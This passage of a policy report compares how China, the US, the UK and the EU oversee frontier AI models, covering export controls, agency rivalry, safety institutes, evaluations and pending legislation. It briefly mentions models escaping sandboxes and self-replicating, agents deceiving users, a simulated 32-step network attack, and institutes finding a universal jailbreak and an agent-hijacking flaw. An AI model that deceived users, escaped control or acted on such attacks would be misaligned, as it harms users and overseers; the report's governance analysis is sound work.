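| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Global top 10 in a leading public evaluation | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The compute threshold matches the one in California's frontier law. On its own it would have caught nothing, partly because Chinese companies have fewer chips and partly because of how they build their models. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given word. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion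 parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the estimate would be:

6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, it would be:

6 × 2.4 trillion × 30 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^26

The same model would then be far above the threshold. Counting total parameters catches models like this one, but a developer can avoid the size test by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

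The ranking test is the loosest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model could need a licence for ranking in the world's top ten on safety.

The list of prohibited technologies matters more for catastrophic risk. It includes AI with powerful cyber capabilities, which Colville describes as high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure similar abilities, and officials could not apply the ban without such evaluations. MOFCOM is a trade ministry, so it would presumably have to borrow evaluators from elsewhere. The ban also gives developers a reason not to test their models too thoroughly, because a company that showed how capable its model was could lose the right to release it abroad.

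Suppose Redleaf trains a model with 2.1 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights. CAC's registration would not stop it, but the export draft would require it to get a licence first. Open-source releases would get an "automatic" licence, and a MOFCOM spokesperson implied that a company could report its release and go ahead at once. But Colville points out that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, and that nobody has set up the equivalent for technology. He expects the ministries mainly to monitor releases, but notes that they could later use the licences to delay or block them.

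If Redleaf's model fell under the cyber ban, Redleaf could not get an export licence for it. The export controls would thus cover one of the largest gaps in registration before the weights spread, but they would not limit what Redleaf did with the model inside China.

Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services. An attacker abroad might benefit from that, but the company would keep its filters and could suspend the attacker's account.

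MOFCOM's spokesperson justified the controls on safety grounds, citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models and chips as mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities and training data as mainly motivated by state security. The breadth of the list supports this reading, since its 40 technologies include solar panel production and gene therapies. A control introduced to protect trade secrets can still keep a dangerous model from spreading, but officials may relax it when the secrets lose their value, even if the model is still dangerous.

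One part took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised list comes into force, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM, including deals already under way. This covers sales and licensing to foreigners, as well as foreign takeovers of the technology's owner. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-weight releases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system and believes Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

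The rest was still a draft in late October. The ministries had allowed a month for comments, so the final list could have different thresholds or a narrower ban.

The takeover rule follows the case of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and an NDRC-led security review then forced its reversal. Together with the export draft, the case shows that power over AI companies is growing outside CAC. But neither MOFCOM nor the NDRC has gained the skill to judge what a model can do, so both would have to rely on someone else's tests.

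### Which agency could lead?

The gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes differs by country. In the United States, the best evaluators already work for the government, at CAISI, while the security agencies have more authority but less experience with models. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories come closest to having both expertise and authority, at least for nuclear risk, because they have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

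The Cyberspace Administration of China has the authority, but most of the testing skill lies outside it. Asia Society found no sign that the institutes with this skill have channels to the police for testing models under classified conditions. Without them, the institutes could measure how well a model answers published biology questions, but might never see the tasks that matter most to the security services.

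Several agencies could claim the lead. The claims below follow Asia Society's account, apart from the recent documents and export controls described above.

| Agency | Basis of its claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registration, the generative AI rules and guidance of TC260 | Little public record of dangerous-capability testing |
| MIIT | Industrial policy, technical standards and the test institute CAICT | Also responsible for promoting the industry |
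| NDRC | Economic planning, AI infrastructure and the Manus review | Not a technical agency |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing of cybercrime and network security | Focused on networks and crime |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence on foreign threats | No public procedure for reviewing models |
| MOFCOM | Export licences | No control over models that stay in China |

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, became a craze in China in early 2026. Its spread was an unplanned test of who would respond to a new danger. MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. The national computer emergency response centre followed in mid-March, and about a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" (Chinese users called running the agent "raising lobsters"). TC260 drafted a guide to installing and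 using the agent safely, and an industry alliance tested the cloud services that offered it.

Many agencies noticed the problem with OpenClaw, which is reassuring, but their warnings were spread over six weeks and mostly advised people on how to use the software. Such advice was probably enough for leaky plug-ins. If a model were copying itself across networks, someone would have to order companies to shut systems down within hours, and the OpenClaw response does not show who that would be.

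CAC and MIIT are now both involved with AI agents. MIIT has promoted China's first national standards for connecting agents, part of a programme that the State Administration for Market Regulation says covers 146 AI standards. Weeks later, on 17 July 2026, CAC launched its own international initiative on trust and interoperability between agents (新京报, *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议*, 2026). Only one of the initiative's ten points is mainly about safety.

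MIIT also has the better testing institute, CAICT. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year included only some of these risks. If CAICT tests for the rest, MIIT could argue that it understands frontier models better than CAC does.

CAC still seems the most likely leader for anything offered to the public. It runs the only review that every public chatbot has to pass, and it guides the committee that writes the standards. It is also listed first on the opinions on agents, and joint documents usually list the lead agency first. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CAC has kept its influence without issuing many new regulations by updating the Framework through TC260 every year. MOFCOM is taking over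 the lead on open weights. No agency is the obvious leader for models that companies use only internally.

Leaders above the ministries would have to decide to close these gaps. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the commission above CAC, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science, technology and economic planning. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. This prevents any one official from controlling the whole field, but it also means CAC might need the agreement of leaders with different priorities if it wanted to rely on another ministry's laboratory.

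### Growth, propaganda and human control

CAC's political position helps and hinders it. CAC can get warnings about AI to the top leadership quickly through Cai. But Cai is also one of the Party's main enforcers of ideological discipline, and CAC's director is a deputy head of the propaganda department. An official in that system would face serious trouble for approving a chatbot that insulted the leadership, but punishment for approving one whose biology capabilities had not been measured is much less certain, because the danger might never come to light.

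China's priority on growth is a bigger obstacle. China wants more than 90 percent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2030. In November, CAC put a Xinhua report (2026) on its website that celebrated the spread of "digital employees". The report cited a survey in which the share of companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. It presents loss of control, along with privacy leaks and agents exceeding their permissions, as a problem holding back wider use.

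This gives officials a reason to care about safety, since companies will not give important work to agents they cannot trust. That incentive is strongest for frequent failures that customers notice. A small chance that a model could help start an epidemic does not slow sales, and an official with an adoption target would see a safeguard against it as only a hindrance.

Statements by China's top leaders have nevertheless become more specific. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, gives more weight to his explicit reference to "loss of control" (*shikong*), his first known use of the term about AI specifically. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping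 grows wary of AI risks* (2026) had already described a shift that month from warnings that AI might go wrong to warnings that it was going wrong.

Chinese officials now have Xi's permission to work on loss of control, and they can quote him when they propose a test. His words don't settle what should happen when a test would delay an important product.

Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown suggests that it would accept little delay. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, a China Daily editorial dismissed their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chinese policymakers generally see AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can manage. That view accommodates compulsory tests more easily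 than a halt to development when nobody knows how to make a model safe.

### Would new safety powers become tools of political control?

An agency that already controls speech might use powers over dangerous AI for the same purpose, and several of the documents give grounds for this worry. The third Framework lists threats to ideological security alongside catastrophic risks, and the emergency guidelines include misinformation among the most severe incidents. The export draft that would ban models capable of escaping sandboxes would also restrict translation systems for languages spoken in China.

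The same powers could be used to prevent catastrophes or to suppress dissent. To catch someone assembling instructions for a weapon, a company has to record what users ask and look for patterns across many conversations. If every AI agent can be linked to a person, investigators can trace an attack. The police could use the same records against someone organising a protest. A rule limited to named catastrophic risks would reduce this danger on paper, but Chinese courts offer little protection against officials who apply such a rule more broadly.

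China's leaders have their own reasons to prevent a catastrophe. An epidemic or an attack on the power grid would threaten their rule as well as their citizens. The party insists on controlling every important institution, so it has particular reason to fear an AI system outside its control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese model with the same abilities could do the same damage.

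Both arguments can be true, and the leaders' interest in survival does not make them good regulators. They may want to prevent a disaster but also to hide a near miss that other developers could learn from. They may also assign their best staff to the risks that embarrass them most often, which usually involve speech.

If China began regulating models that companies use only internally, that would be a fairly clear sign that its regulators were concerned with more than censorship. The public doesn't read these models' output, so overseeing them would do little for censorship but would help a great deal in overseeing the risk of loss of control. The 2023 Measures still exempt such models.

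## What can Western safety institutes test, and what can they compel?

UK AISI and CAISI can test whether a model can break into a company's network, and have done so with some of the world's most capable models. They cannot make a developer hand over a model, postpone a launch or fix a problem they find. CAC can largely compel developers to do these things, but is weaker at this kind of testing.

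### Status, money and agreements

UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Neither has a statute of its own, so each government can change its institute's role without passing a law.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
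| Leadership in late 2026 | Two directors | An acting head, who also runs NIST |
| Developers that have given access | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to delay a launch | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column that calls UK AISI the best-funded agency of its kind. At that rate of spending, the extra £120 million Britain announced in October would pay for almost two more years of work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, confirms the American figure and puts it at about one-eighth of the British one. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would employ at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

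The same story confirms that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The documents that define its work use the old name.

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with individual companies. The early agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, said NIST would receive major new models before and after their public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. Three more companies have since joined, but Asia Society's list of the five does not include Meta.

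British ministers have been reluctant to give UK AISI legal powers. When members of Parliament asked about this in July and October 2025, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That works better for a hospital's diagnostic tool, which has a health regulator, than for a general-purpose model, whose most dangerous user may be someone no regulator supervises. By August 2026, according to ITPro's *Reports*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider a law forcing companies to submit to tests before launch, though he did not promise one.

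The institute still covers a broad range of risks despite its change of name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the new name by listing chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But the government also included risks from autonomous systems in its October 2025 answer, and the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about loss of control in November 2026.

### One evaluation, from request to report

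Halyard, a hypothetical American company, plans to launch a new model in six weeks, and UK AISI wants to test it first.

The institute first asks Halyard for access. Halyard can refuse, as real companies have. In 2024 a House of Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused. Publicly naming them was the strongest step the committee could recommend under existing law.

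If Halyard agrees, the two sides settle which version of the model the institute will test, for how long, and whether Halyard will switch off its refusals and filters. If Halyard offered a week's use of the finished product with every safeguard on, the institute would learn something about the safeguards but could easily underestimate what the model can do. Practical limits can have the same effect even when the developer acts in good faith. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's hosting restricted which tests they could run.

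Halyard can also delay giving evaluators access. Because it controls the launch date, each day of delay leaves them one day less for testing. It may keep training the model in the meantime and launch a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

The evaluators then send their findings to Halyard, which might fix the problem, dispute the method or do nothing. The tests have no pass mark, and no official withholds a registration number until Halyard responds. If a serious finding arrives two days before launch, Halyard's managers decide whether to postpone, and they also bear the cost of a delay.

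The last step, publication, depends on what Halyard and the institute agreed about confidentiality and on whether ministers are willing to let the institute publish. If a finding stays private, the hospitals and banks about to use the model will not learn of it.

If Halyard refuses access, the institute can wait until the model is on sale and use it like any other customer. If the weights are public, it can download them and run whatever tests it likes. The AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, evaluated 16 models in its first year and regularly tested ones that were already public. But testing after release comes too late to stop open weights from spreading, and it doesn't cover models kept for internal use.

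### What a 32-step attack measures

UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which Kimi K3 completed in 1 of 10 attempts, illustrates the skill involved. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

The attack is a demanding test because it is long. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p* and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*^32.

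| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, a model that gets each step right nine times out of ten almost never completes an attack. Raising the completion rate from 3 attacks in 10 to 6 in 10 takes an improvement of only about two percentage points per step, which a test made up of separate short questions might barely detect. Real attacks don't fit these assumptions exactly, because some steps are much harder than others and a model can often recover from a mistake, but small gains in reliability should still matter more as a task gets longer.

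With only ten attempts per version, the true success rates are uncertain. At the 95 percent confidence level, the older version's 3 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and the newer version's 6 with a rate of about 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The results are therefore firm evidence that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, but weaker evidence that the newer version was better at it. The July results for the leading American models, which reached 7 in 10, make it more likely that the improvement was real.

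The institute had to obtain the models, build the network, give the models suitable tools and employ people who could tell a real intrusion from a lucky accident. Because the network had no defenders, even a complete attack is weak evidence that a model could breach a well-defended company. No British law attached a consequence to either result.

### Secret tests for nuclear risk

Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological proliferation. According to Asia Society, no other part of the US government has run ongoing classified evaluations of frontier models.

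A company could not do this testing alone because it lacks the classified knowledge needed to assess the answers. Government scientists can assess them and tell the company what to fix without revealing how to build a bomb.

This testing also led the government and Anthropic to jointly develop classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of dangerous nuclear requests. The two are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. So the government can use its secrets to improve a commercial product without making them public.

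The arrangement is still voluntary, and it covers a narrow danger that governments have decades of secret knowledge about. They have no comparable knowledge of how an AI system might escape human control.

### What the June 2026 order added

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), extended classified testing to cyberattacks and gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

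Agencies use a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses that threshold, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".

The other is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners, who receive the model early so they can use it to strengthen their defences. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

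A month should be long enough for automated tests like the network attack, because evaluators can run many attempts at once. It would be short for a biology experiment with novices, but the order does not require one. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model could be a serious biological danger and still fall below the threshold.

The framework also cannot cover a developer that stays out, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria might be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract hackers. A company that takes part may face harder questions about its training data and its own tests than one that declines, which would give companies a reason to decline.

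The order gives most of the work to the security agencies. It requires them to consult the director of NIST but does not name CAISI. The NSA both sets the standard and judges whether it has been met. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside could catch a mistake, and proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so their independence from the NSA would be less convincing than their independence from the developers.

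### A testing centre close to politics

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mostly from its own government. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as head, when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. The removal is a bad precedent for a centre that needs people who have worked on frontier models, since most of them have worked for one of a few companies.

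His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to an official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall's appointment had always been temporary, so his departure may not have been another dismissal. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while looking for a permanent one, and the post was still vacant in November.

CAISI was also losing influence. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

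The reported June instruction to pause publication is harder to interpret, because CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Officials may have made an exception because the model is Chinese and its weaknesses would not embarrass an American company. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, and in November the Associated Press found that it had still not resumed. If CAISI publishes reports only on foreign models, readers will reasonably doubt that a lack of reports on American models means those models are safe.

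In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics feared that officials might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because an evaluator may gain influence inside government while the public learns less from its work.

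Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that the executive decides in secret. In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Secrecy is unavoidable for nuclear tests but much harder to justify when an AI agent deceives its user, because people who use such agents need to know.

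UK AISI has had a calmer year. Its closeness to ministers has brought it funding and a public platform, but the British government, too, could replace its directors or restrict what they publish without a new law.

### Influence without compulsion

Companies have changed their products because of the institutes' findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, Anthropic said the two institutes had attacked its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests. Anthropic said it restructured the safeguards because patching that one jailbreak would have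 left the underlying weakness in place.

These are the companies' own accounts, and companies are more likely to publicise a flaw they have fixed than one they have left alone. The repairs they describe also suited the developer, since any company would want to know that a stranger can hijack its product, and a one-day fix takes little effort. None of these cases, including the nuclear classifiers, shows an institute persuading a company to give up a profitable launch.

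In June 2026 the US government did hold back a frontier model, but under export law. Asia Society describes an order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, on the grounds that foreign adversaries might jailbreak it. NDTV describes a block on both Fable 5 and Mythos that lasted nearly three weeks, until the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

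The block came in the same month as an order that disclaimed any power to license models. The United States can therefore stop a release in some circumstances, even though its safety institute cannot. It is unclear whether a CAISI test contributed to the decision. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell which capability had triggered the block or what would be enough to lift it.

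UK AISI's clearest influence has been on its own government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

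Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said he would seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He told the institute to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. His office also offered companies independent evaluation but did not require them to accept it. An institute that can convince a prime minister may eventually get a law passed, but that would take far longer than the few weeks before a launch.

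### Does voluntary status win deeper access?

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that companies tell a research partner things they would hide from a regulator. If evaluators cannot fine Halyard or block its launch, its engineers can show them an unfinished model, explain how the filters work and admit what worries them. Under a compulsory system, Halyard's lawyers might hand over only what the law required, so the evaluators would have a right to the model but less help in understanding it.

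The British record partly supports this argument. Narayan called the institute's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had anything similar. Neither country got that access by law, and the EU's legal powers over general-purpose models did not give it comparable early access. Voluntary testing was also under way within a year of the institute's founding, whereas legislation to require it might have taken longer.

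But companies might cooperate for other reasons. UK AISI has skilled staff who find faults that developers want to fix, and a developer might value their help just as much if they worked for a regulator. Companies may also cooperate because they hope to avoid being compelled by law, in which case they could give less access once that threat disappeared.

A more serious objection is that a company can withdraw access when it matters most. Cooperating is easy while a model is unremarkable and its launch is months away, but harder when a rival has just released something better and the evaluators want another three weeks to investigate a worrying result. The companies that refuse altogether may also be the ones that most need testing, so a good record with willing developers is weak evidence of the risk from the rest.

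Private evaluators face the same difficulty. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms to check their safety practices, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what role remains for government testers if companies hire their own. One role is testing against classified knowledge, which only a government can do. A government body is also not paid by the developer, though it may depend on politicians instead, as with CAISI.

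The block on Anthropic's models makes voluntary cooperation riskier for the companies. A developer that lets evaluators discover how dangerous its model is may give the government grounds to stop its sale, even if the evaluators cannot stop it themselves. CAISI can promise to behave like a research partner, but that promise does not bind the rest of the government.

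## How could Western evaluators gain legal power?

Developers can currently refuse an institute's tests or ignore the results. Governments could change that in four ways: by giving the institute legal powers by statute, having a regulator hire its own evaluators, requiring developers to hire private auditors, or using a power that another agency already holds.

| Route | Law required | Time | Power over developers |
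|---|---|---|---|
| Statute for the institute | An act of Parliament or Congress | No British bill yet; one US bill has passed a committee | None under that US bill |
| Regulator with technical staff | A full regulatory law, such as the EU's AI Act | More than five years from the EU's first proposal to enforcement | Can demand access, restrict sales and impose fines |
| Private auditors | A state or federal law | Illinois audits begin in 2028 | Depends on who acts on the audit |
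| Another agency's powers | None | No wait for legislation | Can block a model, but only on that agency's grounds |

### A statute for the institute

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026, although its October plans for AI security included "tweaks to legislation" (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). Burnham has since acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, 2026), but he has put most of his effort into an international agreement. He wants other governments to accept four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. Even if they all accepted it, Britain would still need a law before an expert could insist on seeing a model.

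The Commons business committee wants that law in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the proposed regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and suspend services already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the regulator would enforce their limits. The current session is 2026–27, so a bill would probably have to wait until 2027, and the regulator would then need staff before it could give an order. Burnham has promised to push for major safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* warns that his timeline "could shift dramatically".

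In June 2026, the US House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve H.R. 9363, a bill that would give CAISI a legal basis for five years but no power to regulate anyone. Under the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), developers would still choose whether to sign testing agreements, and the director would choose whether to publish the results.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gave CAISI to regulate that developer's related activities. If Halyard, the hypothetical American developer, gave CAISI a model and worrying results from its own tests, the Commerce Department could not use those results as grounds for restricting the model. A regulator that learned of a serious danger this way might have to find the evidence again from another source. It is unclear whether the ban would also cover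 what CAISI's staff discovered in their own tests.

The bill would also require the White House to include CAISI's director in interagency work on AI policy, which would make the centre harder to sideline. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could hire up to 15 experts outside civil service pay rules. Roll Call reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed amendments to raise the budget to $100 million and remove the limit on experts, but withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

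A different bill would make testing compulsory and assign it to a different agency, the NSA. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching.

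However, if the government missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but a shortage of evaluators would lead to approval by default. Under China's registration system, a shortage of reviewers instead keeps models off the market, because they can't launch without a registration number.

Two senior Democratic senators would give the government's technical staff a larger role. Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Maria Cantwell's principles include a federal testing role, judging by the title of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Either plan could give CAISI more work without giving it the final decision.

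### A regulator with its own evaluators

The EU started by passing a law. Since 2 August 2026, that law has allowed the EU AI Office, acting for the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

If Halyard sold its model in Europe, the office could first demand documents. If these were not enough, or if the office suspected a systemic risk, it could evaluate the model through a programming interface or ask for deeper access, including source code. It could then require safeguards, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. Halyard could be fined for refusing access or breaking the rules.

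The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Halyard's turnover were €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million, which its managers would have to take seriously even with a valuable launch at stake. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The American FRONTIER Act, a bill described below, would set the threshold at 10^26. The largest Chinese training run known in October 2026 used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is below the American threshold but above the European one, so the European rule would cover the model if its developer offered it in the EU.

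The Code of Practice adds checks before launch for companies that follow it. According to Zhang and colleagues, these companies must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier. They must also choose "trigger points" for further tests, such as a certain amount of training compute. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on its severity. A company has two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report does not count as an admission of guilt, which should make companies less inclined to delay reporting while they consult lawyers.

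The AI Office does not approve models before they go on sale, so Halyard could launch without waiting for a reply. The office is better placed to correct a provider that breaks the rules over several months than to stop a dangerous open-weight release on the day it happens.

The office also needs people who can test a model. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate one on its behalf, so the office could manage with fewer evaluators than UK AISI. It would still need enough skilled staff to choose the experts, set the tests and defend the conclusions against a company that knows its own model better. It is unclear how many of its staff could do this.

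The office's powers were only four months old in early December 2026, which is too short a time to judge them. A case could easily take longer than that to go from a request for documents to a fine. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### Private auditors backed by law

American states have turned to private auditors partly because few states could afford a testing institute. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The audits it requires begin in 2028, which gives auditors time to hire staff but leaves new models outside the requirement for more than a year.

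An audit law must specify who may act as an auditor and what happens after a bad finding. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. A developer that failed certification would not have had that defence but could still have released its model.

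AB 1405, as introduced, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps expose dishonest auditors, but it does not show that an auditor can tell whether a model would help someone culture a pathogen.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act addresses this question more fully. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The duties in this table come from Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each level also carries the duties of the levels above it.

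| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations | Report serious safety incidents and publish a risk report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit |
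| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Halyard would have to give its verifier unredacted records at any time, and breaking this part of the Act could cost it up to $1 million per violation per day. That penalty could quickly exceed what Halyard would gain by hiding a report.

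If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so the secretary could stop Halyard for up to 135 days before needing a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Unlike China's Interim Measures, this power would cover a model running only inside Halyard.

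Most bad findings would not indicate an imminent catastrophe. The verifier might find, for example, that Halyard's safeguards against biological misuse were weak but that nobody seemed likely to exploit them soon. That finding might embarrass Halyard or support a penalty for breaking its own framework, but it would not justify an emergency order.

The verifier would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's standard for acceptable mitigation. Testing might establish that a model makes a certain attack easier, but it can't determine how many deaths faster drug discovery would justify. The Commons committee would leave that decision to ministers, who answer to voters, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a private company hired by Halyard would make it first.

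Because developers choose their own verifiers, a strict firm could lose business to a lenient one. To guard against this, the bill would license the firms and have Congress's audit office report every year on their independence. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, objected that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point is strongest for weapons tests that rely on classified knowledge, and much weaker for checking whether a company followed its own procedures.

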